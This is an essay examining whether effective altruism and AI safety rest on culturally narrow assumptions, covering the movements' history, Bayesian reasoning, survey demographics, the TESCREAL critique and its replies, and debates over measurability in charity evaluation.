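# Cultural assumptions about evidence, value and future people in effective altruism and AI safety

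## The communities and the ideas they share

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good per unit of money or time. The rationalist community is the network around the website LessWrong. Its members try to improve their reasoning, mainly with ideas from probability and decision theory. AI safety here means the field that works to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control, though people inside and outside the field dispute its scope. Much of the field grew out of EA and the rationalist community.

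Critics, including some members, argue that the effective altruism and AI safety communities mistake their own ideas about evidence, good outcomes and future people for universal ones, when those ideas are particular to a small, highly educated and mostly Western group. If the critics are right, some of AI safety's priorities may reflect who happened to build the field. Defenders reply that an argument is not weaker just because only a few kinds of people have made it.

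### Origins

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) in 2000. He first wanted to hasten superhuman AI, then came to think it would by default be lethal. From 2006 he wrote long essays on bias and probability for the blog Overcoming Bias, alongside the economist Robin Hanson, and in 2009 he started LessWrong. He wanted to teach people to reason partly because he thought few would otherwise take the danger seriously. He also wrote Harry Potter fan fiction for the same purpose. In LessWrong's 2024 reader survey, 21.9% of respondents had found the site through it, more than by any other route.

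Effective altruism began with a focus on global poverty. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that achieve the most per donation. Two years later the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Insecticide-treated bed nets became the movement's standard example of a good use of money because a net costs a few dollars and randomised trials had shown that nets prevent child deaths from malaria.

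Rationalists and effective altruists were in contact from early on. Oxford also housed the Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom studied existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) presented the worry about AI as an academic argument. Members of the two groups read each other's forums, worked in the same buildings and increasingly relied on the same donors.

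AI safety is now bigger than that overlap. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022. The Centre for Effective Altruism still runs a small annual meeting for AI safety leaders, the Summit on Existential Security, and *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the views of 59 attendees of the 2026 meeting. One commenter objected that the organisers had drawn heavily on a single intellectual cluster, which he guessed accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Even as a guess, this is a reason not to treat EA and AI safety as the same group of people.

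### Credence, updating and expected value

Rationalists like to state a belief as a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Many people in AI safety have picked up the habit. The 59 summit attendees gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%.

New evidence should change a credence by a definite amount, which Bayes' rule gives. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

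P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the credence before seeing the evidence, P(H | E) is the credence afterwards, and P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. To decide what to do, one then computes expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

Suppose a donor can spend a fixed budget on bed nets or on a new vaccination drive. The nets will almost certainly avert 15 deaths. The drive will avert 30 if it works and none if it fails, and the donor thinks it has a 0.2 probability of working. Its expected value is 0.2 × 30 = 6 deaths averted, so the nets have the higher expected value.

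Then a trial of the drive comes back positive, as such trials do 80% of the time when a drive works and 10% of the time when it does not. The chance of a true positive was 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and of a false positive 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The new credence is therefore 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or two thirds. The drive's expected value rises to 20, so the donor should switch.

Bayes' rule does not determine the 0.2 that the donor started with. A second donor who started at 0.02 and saw the same trial would update just as correctly to about 0.14 and keep buying nets. Much of the later argument about probabilities in AI safety is about where these starting numbers come from when no trial is possible.

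Expected value also gives weight to long shots. A one-in-10,000 chance of averting a million deaths has an expected value of 100 deaths averted, which is more than either the nets or the drive. Someone who accepts this arithmetic, and who thinks AI might kill everyone, has a reason to look at AI even if the chance of helping is small.

### Ranking causes, and the move from nets to AI

Effective altruists usually compare whole problems before they compare projects, and they ask three things about each. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how far extra effort would go towards solving it, and neglectedness is how little effort it gets already. A common formal version multiplies the three:

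good per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The middle units cancel, so the product is good done per dollar. The last factor is large when a field is small, because one dollar is a bigger share of the total.

AI risk scored well on this test in the early 2010s because the stakes were high and hardly anyone was working on the problem. The possible loss included everyone alive and, for anyone who gives future people equal weight, everyone who might live after them. Tractability was, and still is, the hard factor to estimate.

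The formula also implies that a field's ranking should change as the field grows. By the headcounts above, one more full-time worker added 0.25% to the field in 2022 and about 0.09% in 2025, so the neglectedness factor fell by nearly two thirds in three years. Someone who ranks AI as high as before must think that its lead was large enough to outweigh the fall, or that its importance or tractability has increased.

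Some members partly changed their minds about which causes to prioritise. Global health and poverty dominated in 2015, according to *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan's digest of results from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In the organisation's 2024 survey, AI risk and global health both ranked near the top.

How deep the change goes is disputed. The company AE Studio polled about 250 active effective altruists, and *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that they rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk. They also wrongly predicted that other members would put AI first. A researcher who works on the larger EA Survey replied that, in its data, the most engaged members favour AI and biosecurity, while less engaged members lean towards global poverty.

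The two teams asked different questions. A respondent can call every cause "promising", whereas respondents to the EA Survey had to say how far each cause should be a priority for resources. AE Studio's team said it would trust the larger survey more as a guide to action, which seems right. If the larger survey is the better guide, the members most likely to staff EA organisations are also the most likely to favour AI.

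### Who the members are

Nobody has a membership list to sample from, so every figure below comes from people who chose to answer. Rethink Priorities ran the latest EA Survey in late 2024. The invitation, *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024), was open to anyone engaged with the community "however loosely", and readers could share the link. The survey drew 2,078 respondents, and its organisers suspect that less engaged members are under-represented. LessWrong's 2024 survey, an open call on the site, drew 279 respondents.

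Two recent samples of AI safety researchers contain rather different people. AE Studio recruited about 125 alignment researchers by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, which favours people who read those sites. Alignment is the technical work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics. It recruited them mostly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, but also through open calls on social media and searches for people who had written influential papers. Of the 93, 70.9% worked in academia. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gives figures for about 540 AI researchers in general, who serve as a comparison group.

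| Group | Respondents | Men | Where they live | Ethnicity | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists, 2024 | 2,078 | 68.8% | US 34.4%, UK 13.5%, rest of Europe 32% | 75% White, 10.3% Asian | Median 31 |
| LessWrong readers, 2024 | 279 | 91.6% (sex at birth) | US 49.3%, UK 6.9%, Canada 6.6% | 77.9% White (non-Hispanic) | Median 31 |
| Alignment researchers, 2024 | About 125 | 84% | – | – | Mostly under 30 |
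| AI safety and ethics researchers, 2026 | 93 | – | North America 47.3%, Europe 44.1% | – | – |
| AI researchers at large, 2025 | About 540 | 85.3% | North America 45.2%, Europe 33%, Asia 18.1% | – | – |

The 84% for alignment researchers is shaky, since the same write-up elsewhere gives a ratio of almost nine men to one woman.

Every group is highly educated. Among the 1,652 effective altruists who named a university, almost 30% had attended one ranked in the world's top 25, and almost 80% had attended one in the top 200. About 70% of the LessWrong respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, and more than half worked in or studied computing. In the 2026 sample of safety and ethics researchers, 67.8% had a PhD or were completing one.

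Few people in these communities are religious. On LessWrong, 77.9% of survey respondents called themselves atheists and 10.9% agnostics. In Rethink Priorities' surveys before 2024, a large majority of effective altruists reported no religion, and the answers barely changed between 2019 and 2022. Rethink Priorities left religion out of its 2024 questionnaire for lack of space.

The make-up of EA has changed only a little. Men were 70.2% of survey respondents in 2019, 66.2% in 2022 and 68.8% in 2024. The rise after 2022 may partly reflect who answered, because the 2024 sample was about 40% smaller than the previous one. People in low- and middle-income countries, where more than four fifths of humanity lives, made up about 7% of the 2024 sample.

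*Studying People to Study AI* describes its own sample as skewed towards WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) contexts. Psychologists coined the term for the kind of society most of their research subjects come from. It fits all of these groups, with two qualifications. First, the shortage of women is not specific to alignment research, since AI research at large is about as male. Second, where researchers live may differ from where they grew up. Only 18.1% of AI researchers at large live in Asia, but 49.3% come from there, so some safety researchers living in the West may also have grown up in Asia.

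### What a narrow membership can show

If ten people examine an argument independently and all accept it, their agreement is decent evidence that the argument is sound. But if all ten learned to think from the same essays, the tenth person's acceptance adds very little, because that person would probably have accepted the argument whether or not it was sound. So a group with similar schooling, work and reading should expect its members to share some mistakes, and the people who would have spotted them may be absent. The group should discount its own consensus accordingly.

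None of this proves that any particular belief is false. Robert Boyle and his colleagues at the early Royal Society were a narrower group than any in the table, but anyone can repeat Boyle's experiment and find that the pressure of a gas rises as its volume falls. No experiment can show whether a person born in the year 3000 matters as much as one alive today, so people who hold that view rely more on the judgement of those around them. It seems to me that a community's membership matters most for premises of this kind.

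Rethink Priorities compared the movement's members across countries in 2024 and found much the same ranking of causes everywhere, with AI risk somewhat higher in the UK and the rest of Europe than elsewhere. On a score for how strongly people favour long-term causes over near-term ones, the UK and the US differed by about 0.18, where the standard deviation within each country was around 1. These similarities don't show that culture has little influence, because the members in each country aren't a random sample of its people. People in Jakarta or Lagos who find the movement's premises strange mostly don't join it, so they don't fill in the survey.

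Interviews have the same limit. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 experts, chosen partly for diversity of opinion, between March 2023 and February 2024. All 17 already gave some credit to the idea that AI is an existential risk, so the interviews could not capture disagreement from people who reject it. Within this group, seven accepted to some degree the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. Some named insularity and too much reliance on theoretical argument among the field's mistakes.

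## What makes an assumption cultural

A cultural assumption is a premise that a group relies on but seldom argues for. Members share it because of the group's history and membership, while other traditions reasonably reject it. Such a premise may still be true. A shared background matters most for premises that no experiment can settle.

Cultural assumptions are easy to confuse with cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in thinking. In anchoring, for example, people's estimates shift towards an irrelevant number they have just seen. Psychologists can call this an error because everyone agrees that the number should have no effect. There is usually no such agreement that a cultural assumption is mistaken. Rationalists have trained against biases since the community's early days, but this training may not reveal cultural assumptions, because a person can reason flawlessly from a premise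 they have never examined.

Cultural assumptions also differ from beliefs that come from material interests. A researcher who owns shares in an AI company gains if people think the company is careful, and she may come to think so herself for that reason. That belief would probably weaken if she sold the shares, whereas a cultural assumption would remain, because she has it in common with friends and colleagues who never owned any.

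Some of effective altruism's premises have long-standing public defences. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that a person's distance from us makes no difference to our duty to help them, and readers who disagree can say which step they reject. But a student who picks up the same idea from friends, and has never heard a case against it, is assuming it. So whether a group argues for a premise or assumes it depends on the group's habits as well as on what has been published.

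An idea can also start in one place and hold everywhere. Mathematicians in India devised decimal numerals with a zero, and sums done with them come out the same in Lima as in Delhi. People from any tradition can learn the system and check the results.

### Four tests

Four questions help to tell these cases apart. They are a working yardstick, and nobody has validated them as an instrument.

1. Is the premise in use? Some decision or argument of the group must depend on it, whatever members say when somebody asks them about it.
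2. Does it go unargued? Members rarely defend it to each other, and newcomers absorb it without hearing the case against.
3. Do other traditions reasonably reject it? "Reasonably" means that people who understand the premise reject it for reasons they can state, and that those reasons don't rest on a factual mistake.
4. Would replacing it change the conclusion?

If the answer to each of the first three questions is yes, the premise is probably a cultural assumption. The fourth question is about whether that matters for a given conclusion.

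In the ultimatum game, an experiment from economics, one player receives a sum of money and offers a share to another. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but university students in rich countries often refused offers below about 20%. They usually offered 40 to 50% themselves. Results from these students alone don't show that people in general regard something near half as fair.

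In the late 1990s the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game with the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon. Their average offer was 26%, compared with 48% among students in Los Angeles, and they almost never refused a low one. Henrich and his colleagues then ran it in 15 small-scale societies, where average offers ranged from 26% to 58%.

Economists built general theories of fairness on the behaviour of students, mostly without arguing that students can stand in for humanity. Alvin Roth and colleagues had compared players in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo in 1991 and found fairly small differences, but these players were students too. People elsewhere had sensible reasons to play differently. Many Machiguenga saw no point in refusing free money and thought the second player had been unlucky in the draw for roles. Some players refused offers of more than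 half among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, where accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt.

Without the premise, it is no longer plausible that people everywhere expect about half. They may still all care about more than their own money, which remains plausible because players did not behave as pure self-interest predicts in any of the 15 societies. An assumption can therefore be cultural, and even wrong, without undermining every related conclusion.

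Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan collected many such results in *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), the paper that introduced the term WEIRD. They cited a count in which 96% of the subjects in leading psychology journals came from countries with 12% of the world's population. Those subjects were also outliers on many measures, which makes them a poor basis for generalising about humans.

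### The argument from eugenics

None of the four tests depends on where a premise came from, but the best-known critique of the ideas behind AI development is genealogical, meaning that it judges ideas by their origins. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, made this argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which they drafted in 2023 and published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024.

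TESCREAL is their acronym for seven ideologies. Transhumanists want to use technology to give people longer lives and greater abilities. Extropians and modern cosmists both hope that humanity will spread through space and create posthuman minds. Singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon. The other three are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority.

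The target is the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, gives the materials of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Eugenics had two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton and faded in the 1970s. Its followers tried to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to "improve" people within one generation.
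2. First-wave eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other six ideologies have close ties to it.
3. The seven communities still overlap, and they share a picture of the future in which AGI brings either utopia or doom.
4. The discriminatory attitudes of first-wave eugenics are still pervasive among them.
5. Their ideas and money drive the race to build AGI.
6. That race harms people now, and marginalised groups most of all.

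Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should give up on AGI and build systems with a well-defined purpose.

The historical link to eugenics is strongest at its start. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, and two years later he became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But the movement now called transhumanism is younger. Globaia, in a digest of the paper for general readers, dates it to the late 1980s. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both took part in it, so the link does extend to AI safety, but it is only one of several influences. Effective altruism also draws on Singer's argument about distant strangers and on randomised trials in medicine. The hope of building a machine with general intelligence predates Huxley's essay, since the scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth workshop already wanted to simulate every feature of intelligence. The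 philosopher Seth Lazar has made a similar complaint, calling the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and saying that it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is in the eye of the beholder.

To support the claim about attitudes, Gebru and Torres quote prominent figures, point to support for Charles Murray, who is notorious for his writing on race and IQ, and note how much these communities talk about intelligence. Some of the quotations are damning, such as a 1996 email to an extropian mailing list in which Bostrom wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He apologised for it in 2023. Still, "pervasive" is a claim about how many people hold a view, which quotations from leaders can't establish. That would require surveying members and comparing them with similar people outside, such as other software engineers.

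The claim about influence has more in its favor. The founders of the AI company DeepMind met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Gebru and Torres are also careful to allow that many people who work on AGI don't realize how close they are to these ideologies, and that the ideologies can drive the race to build AGI without everyone in it believing them.

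### The harms, and an attempt to measure one

Gebru and Torres describe several present harms. Huge models use a lot of energy and water, and their makers cannot properly document their training data. Companies that describe AI as humanlike can avoid responsibility for how they treat workers and users. Talk of existential risk lets the same companies call themselves safety organisations.

Gebru and Torres's most technical point is that a system meant to do anything cannot be tested properly. The abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints in part, contrasts AGI with systems that have specific applications. Engineers can test a system built for a particular job against that job, but they cannot list everything a general system should and should not do. A defender would answer that developers do test general systems for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons,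 and can add tests as they learn. Gebru and Torres could reply that those tests are weak evidence about uses nobody thought to test. Both sides can argue this engineering question without referring to Galton.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes how other critics, who work in AI ethics, use the genealogy to deny the moral and intellectual legitimacy of safety research itself. These critics also suspect that elites focus on extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to affect them.

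*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) accepts the descent from eugenics and measures how often AI safety papers mention race and harm to society. It draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as humanity as a whole. Silva and Oduro expected safety research to treat racial harm as a matter of bias and leave it to others, and they stated in advance which results would count against them. They then used language models to help classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11% of safety papers, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

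The definitions explain part of that gap. The models gave each paper a single main label, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, while the definition of safety covered misalignment, misuse and loss of control. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore usually count as ethics, even if it called itself safety research. The definitions less easily explain Silva and Oduro's finding that, across the whole collection, only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in safety terms.

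The two fields do divide the subject between them, but the count can't show that eugenics is the reason, because ordinary specialisation would produce the same pattern. Researchers on race and AI already had their own conferences, and three ethics venues published 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of those on race. The genealogy would have more support if safety researchers with stronger ties to transhumanism paid less attention to race than other safety researchers do.

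### One ideology or many

The best-known reply is Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan objects that the label groups together people who disagree about nearly everything that matters. Gebru and Torres apply it to both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks anyone who delays AI is to blame for deaths it could have prevented. In Brennan's view, Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven ideas as holding them all, although plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists or extropians. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that he has never met a cosmist.

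Brennan also disputes that the ideas are dangerous. Torres relies heavily on thought experiments, such as Bostrom's argument that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh the certain deaths of many living people. Brennan replies that philosophers discuss repugnant cases all the time and hardly anyone acts on them. Effective altruists talk of "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they refuse to follow an argument once its conclusion becomes too extreme. Brennan admits that few of them can say why they got off where they did, and that they are unusual in acting on philosophical conclusions at all. These admissions seem to weaken Brennan's reply considerably. If people have no stated reasons for stopping where they do, then something other than argument determines where they stop, and shared custom is an obvious candidate.

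The same essay argues that the real disagreement is about facts. People who think AI might kill everyone within 30 years worry about AI, and people who don't think so worry about climate change. This explanation is incomplete because there is no trial to settle that probability, so people's estimates depend heavily on the credence they start with, which they may have picked up from the people around them.

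Brennan and Torres agree more about shared premises than the tone of their exchange suggests. Brennan compares Yudkowsky and Andreessen to a Democrat and a Republican, who hardly think to mention that they both believe in elections and equal laws, though a medieval peasant would notice it at once. Similarly, Brennan writes, both sides in the AI dispute assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon get very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that humanity's descendants can and should spread across the stars. Brennan, a sympathetic insider, calls this worldview unspoken and often invisible to those who hold it, so by Brennan's account it meets the first two tests.

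Torres has stressed the same likeness. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and those who want to accelerate AI have "more or less identical" visions of the future. RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that Torres still regards the two sides as members of one family, even after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. People who share premises may still want opposite policies, just as two politicians who believe in elections may vote differently on a tax. It would be unfair to hold Yudkowsky responsible for Andreessen's conclusions, but it is reasonable to ask both of them to defend the premises they share.

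The premise that human minds aren't special is in use, because it supports the expectation that machines can match people at everything. It is less clearly unargued than Brennan implies, since Yudkowsky has defended it at length, though newer members may absorb it without argument. Many Christians, Muslims and Hindus reject it because they believe in a soul. The effect of replacing it depends on what "special" means. If people have abilities that no machine could ever match, forecasts of superhuman AI fail. If people are special because they have a soul or consciousness, the forecasts may hold, because a machine without either could still take over a power grid.

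### When origins bear on belief

Brennan's essay doesn't address the descent from eugenics. The standard objection to that part of the argument is that it commits the genetic fallacy, judging a belief merely by how it arose. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the example of passive smoking. Researchers in Nazi Germany discovered that smoke harms bystanders, and the German term for passive smoking dates from that period. When Western countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry publicized the connection, which was real but didn't make smoke any less harmful.

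Correlation and regression are another example. Galton, a eugenicist, introduced them partly to study heredity, and researchers now use them to detect racial bias in algorithms. That origin didn't make the methods discriminatory. In the summary on its website, DAIR uses the words "as a result" to link the eugenic roots of the AGI project to today's discriminatory attitudes. Supporting that causal claim requires evidence of how the attitudes were passed on, such as through teachers, institutions or selective recruitment.

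Sometimes the origin of a belief should trouble the person who holds it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe, correctly, that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who learns that their belief came only from the pill should suspend it until they have looked for evidence, because the pill would have produced the same belief if Napoleon had won. Philosophers call this kind of argument a debunking argument.

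Let H be a claim and B the fact that a group has come to believe it. If the group would have come to believe H with the same probability whether or not H was true, then P(B | H) = P(B), and Bayes' rule reduces to P(H | B) = P(H). An outsider therefore learns nothing about H from the group's belief. Suppose the outsider starts with a credence of 0.2 in H. If the group had a 90% chance of believing H if it was true and a 30% chance if it was false, the outsider's credence should rise to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43. If the chance was 90% either way, the credence should stay at 0.2.

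A debunking argument can therefore remove a belief's apparent support without showing that the belief is false, and it has no effect on evidence that an outsider can check. To debunk the worry that humans will lose control of AI, a critic would have to show that the field would have developed it even if AI were harmless. The early members knew each other's work and formed the worry long before anyone had built a capable system, which suggests that this could be so. However, other people have come to the same worry by different routes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who spent his career largely outside these communities, has said he considers replacement by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Silva and Oduro quote him as an example of misplaced priorities, but his case also weakens the idea that only one subculture could have produced the worry.

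A belief's origins can also count in its favour. Queloz, in *How Genealogies Can Affect the Space of Reasons*, discusses genealogies that explain a practice by the need it first met. If people had a good reason to adopt the practice, and the reason still holds, its history gives them a reason to keep it. This argument fails if the practice's function has changed, which Queloz calls continuity failure. For example, stating beliefs as numbers lets forecasters score their predictions against what happens. That reason is missing for an event that can happen only once and that nobody would survive to score, so using numbers there needs a different defence.

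Gebru and Torres also face the problem of continuity. A researcher who borrows a concept from transhumanism to study deception in language models may be using it for a different purpose than the one transhumanism served for Huxley in 1957. The critic has to show that the concept still serves that earlier purpose.

### The critics' own origins

An argument against a belief based on its origins can also be self-defeating. Ratcliffe (2025), in an Oxford thesis on genealogy, raises this objection alongside the genetic fallacy. If having a particular history were enough to discredit a belief, it would also discredit the critic's beliefs, including the belief that a belief's history can discredit it.

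Gebru and Torres judge AGI by standards that have their own histories. They invoke the testing practices of modern engineering and a principle of equal treatment shaped largely by Western law and political thought, and they published in an academic journal. Silva and Oduro are among the critics who have noticed this difficulty. They do not treat AI ethics as faultless, and they cite work by Abeba Birhane and colleagues that criticizes the field for its roots in Western philosophy. According to that work, Western philosophers tend to approach ethical questions as theoretical puzzles whose answers hold for everyone. Critics make much the same complaint about effective altruists.

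The four tests also apply to a premise that critics of AI safety often rely on, that documented harms should come before predicted ones. They use it whenever they call existential risk a distraction, often without defending it. Others reject it on reasonable grounds. Health officials stockpile vaccines against pandemics that have not happened, and the precautionary principle in European environmental law allows governments to act before the science is settled. Without the premise, critics would have to compare the size and likelihood of a predicted catastrophe with those of present discrimination, and the catastrophe might sometimes come first.

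Critics can accept all this and keep their criticisms, since a standard with a local history can still have good arguments behind it. Silva and Oduro, for instance, don't need to put documented harms first as a matter of principle. They argue that anti-Blackness, which justified slavery and still causes deaths, is a catastrophe, and that safety researchers have defined the word too narrowly to include it. A safety researcher can answer this claim about what should count as a catastrophe without knowing where it came from.

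## Measured results as evidence

Effective altruists began by asking charities for measured results. They trusted evidence from randomised trials most, and they compared programmes by the cost of one unit of benefit, such as a death averted.

In a trial of bed nets, researchers randomly choose which villages receive nets. Because the choice is random, the two groups should be alike on average in wealth, rainfall and everything else, including things nobody recorded. If clearly fewer children then die in the villages with nets, the nets are the most likely reason. A charity that only compares villages before and after it arrives can't rule out that deaths fell because a dry year reduced the mosquitoes.

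### From a trial to a cost-effectiveness figure

A trial shows what happened in one place, but a donor wants to know what the next dollar will achieve elsewhere. The calculation below uses GiveWell's benchmark and threshold, but the other figures are invented round numbers for a bednet programme.

1. In the trial, 20% fewer young children died each year in the villages with nets.
2. The new programme will run in another region, where mosquitoes resist the insecticide better and some families already own nets. The analyst therefore halves the effect to 10%. If 10 in every 1,000 young children there die each year, the nets will avert one death per 1,000 children covered.
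3. Covering a young child for a year costs $5, including transport and the nets that go to older people. Averting one death therefore costs $5,000.
4. To compare nets with programmes that raise incomes, the analyst needs a moral weight, a number that says how much one kind of good outcome counts against another. GiveWell counts doubling the consumption of a person who lives on $2.15 a day as one unit. If averting a child's death counts as 100 units, the nets produce 100 / 5,000 = 0.02 units per dollar.
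5. GiveWell's benchmark, which represents cash given to very poor people, produces about 0.003 units per dollar. The nets do 6.7 times as much good, and GiveWell's bar in May 2026 was 6 times the benchmark, so the programme passes.

Only the 20% comes from the trial. An analyst could cut the effect to 8%, or assign 80 units to a child's death, without contradicting the trial. Either change would give a multiple of 5.3, and the analyst would reject the programme.

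The adjustments in real models can be larger than these. GiveWell cuts the measured benefit of deworming pills by 87%, partly because the evidence rests on one long-term study. The Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell’s numbers* points out that there are now two such studies and suggests, as a pure guess, a cut of 80%. That would leave 20% of the benefit instead of 13%, an increase of more than half. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* reports that GiveWell's staff looked for flaws in their own models and found that their assumptions about insecticide resistance and the durability of nets were out of date.

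Until November 2025, GiveWell compared every programme with the cash grants of the charity GiveDirectly. New research then persuaded it that those grants do three to four times as much good as it had thought. GiveWell kept its old estimate as the unit of comparison, so the cash programme now scores three to four, which is still below GiveWell's bar for funding.

GiveWell calls its figures "extremely rough" and also considers other factors, such as a charity's track record. Its best defence of its moral weights is that anyone who funds one programme over another has ranked their outcomes, at least implicitly. Writing the weights down lets other people dispute them, and GiveWell has also paid for a survey of how people in Ghana and Kenya would set them.

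### The charge of measurability bias

Randomised trials suit programmes that a charity can introduce village by village, and whose effects appear soon and are easy to count. Researchers cannot randomly choose which of 50 countries gets an independent judiciary.

In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), the philosopher Alice Crary starts from what economists and political theorists call the institutional critique. Effective altruists' metrics are best at detecting the short-term effects of single actions, but much suffering has political and economic causes that only coordinated action over many years can remove. Evaluators who rely on the metrics will therefore underrate such action, an error that critics call measurability bias. Since donors follow the ratings, they give less to the movements that might have removed those causes.

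Crary's main evidence comes from animal charities. In 2019 Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that applies EA's methods, gave its two highest ratings to nine organisations, eight of which worked on farmed animals. Six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and two sought structural change. The evaluators said they were more confident in their estimates of short-term welfare gains than in their estimates of what structural change would achieve.

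This count is small and leaves out the organisations the evaluators passed over. One of the two structural organisations, the Good Food Institute, is also an awkward case for Crary. It promotes meat grown from animal cells. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott report in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (2025) that Animal Charity Evaluators recommended another cultured-meat group, New Harvest, while calling its own cost-effectiveness calculation for the group too speculative. Animal Charity Evaluators guessed that competitive cultured meat might be 10 to 70 years away. So these evaluators would back a project they couldn't measure when it was a technology. Their ratings fit a preference for technology over politics at least as well as a preference for the measurable.

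Crary also describes groups whose work she thinks the ratings miss, such as vegan organisations in Black and Brown neighbourhoods of the United States that work through churches and local markets. An evaluator can easily count leaflets but can't easily measure a slow change in what a congregation thinks is normal to eat. *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (2023), edited by Adams, Crary and Gruen, collects essays by activists and scholars who make similar complaints. In a talk, *Letter to a Young Philosopher* (2020), Crary explained that she had written her own critique for a group project that began at an animal law summit. This origin helps explain why so many of her examples concern animals.

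Better metrics would not satisfy her, because she thinks people recognise what matters in a social situation through a trained moral sensibility. No neutral observer, in her view, could add up the outcomes and find the "most good". She follows the philosopher Philippa Foot in treating the welfare of others as one aim within morality, beside aims such as giving people what they are owed. On this view, a campaign to return stolen land would be right because the land belongs to the claimants, whether or not their incomes rose. This argument depends on a disputed theory of value, but the institutional critique does not. Even someone who accepts the theory must still find out which of two land campaigns is more likely to get the land back if they can fund only one.

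### Policy grants and failed programmes

Defenders of EA mostly treat the institutional critique as advice on how to apply their method better. According to *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer accept that some EA programmes have relied too heavily on trials, and want evaluators to learn from history and social theory how movements succeed. Jeff McMahan (2016), in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, says that the best criticisms from development economists concern priorities and means, and that these critics share EA's ends. Crary objects that these replies leave open whether causal effects are the right standard at all for judging an attempt to change a society's norms.

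Large funders no longer require trials. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder close to EA, recommended more than $170 million in grants to organisations working on AI risk, pandemics, criminal justice reform and animal welfare. Nobody can run a randomised trial on preventing an engineered pandemic. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still pays for bed nets, including $22 million for the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2025–26. A critic could fairly answer that research and policy advice are very different from the grassroots movements Crary has in mind.

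Another reply is that untested programmes often fail. From the 1970s, American "Scared Straight" programmes took teenagers into prisons so that inmates could frighten them away from crime. Many of the people running them were sure they worked. Reviewers who pooled the randomised trials found that the teenagers who went were more likely to offend afterwards than those who didn't. One effective altruist interviewed by Taillandier and colleagues complained that trials are expensive and then show "barely any difference", and thought that people had grown tired of so much rigour.

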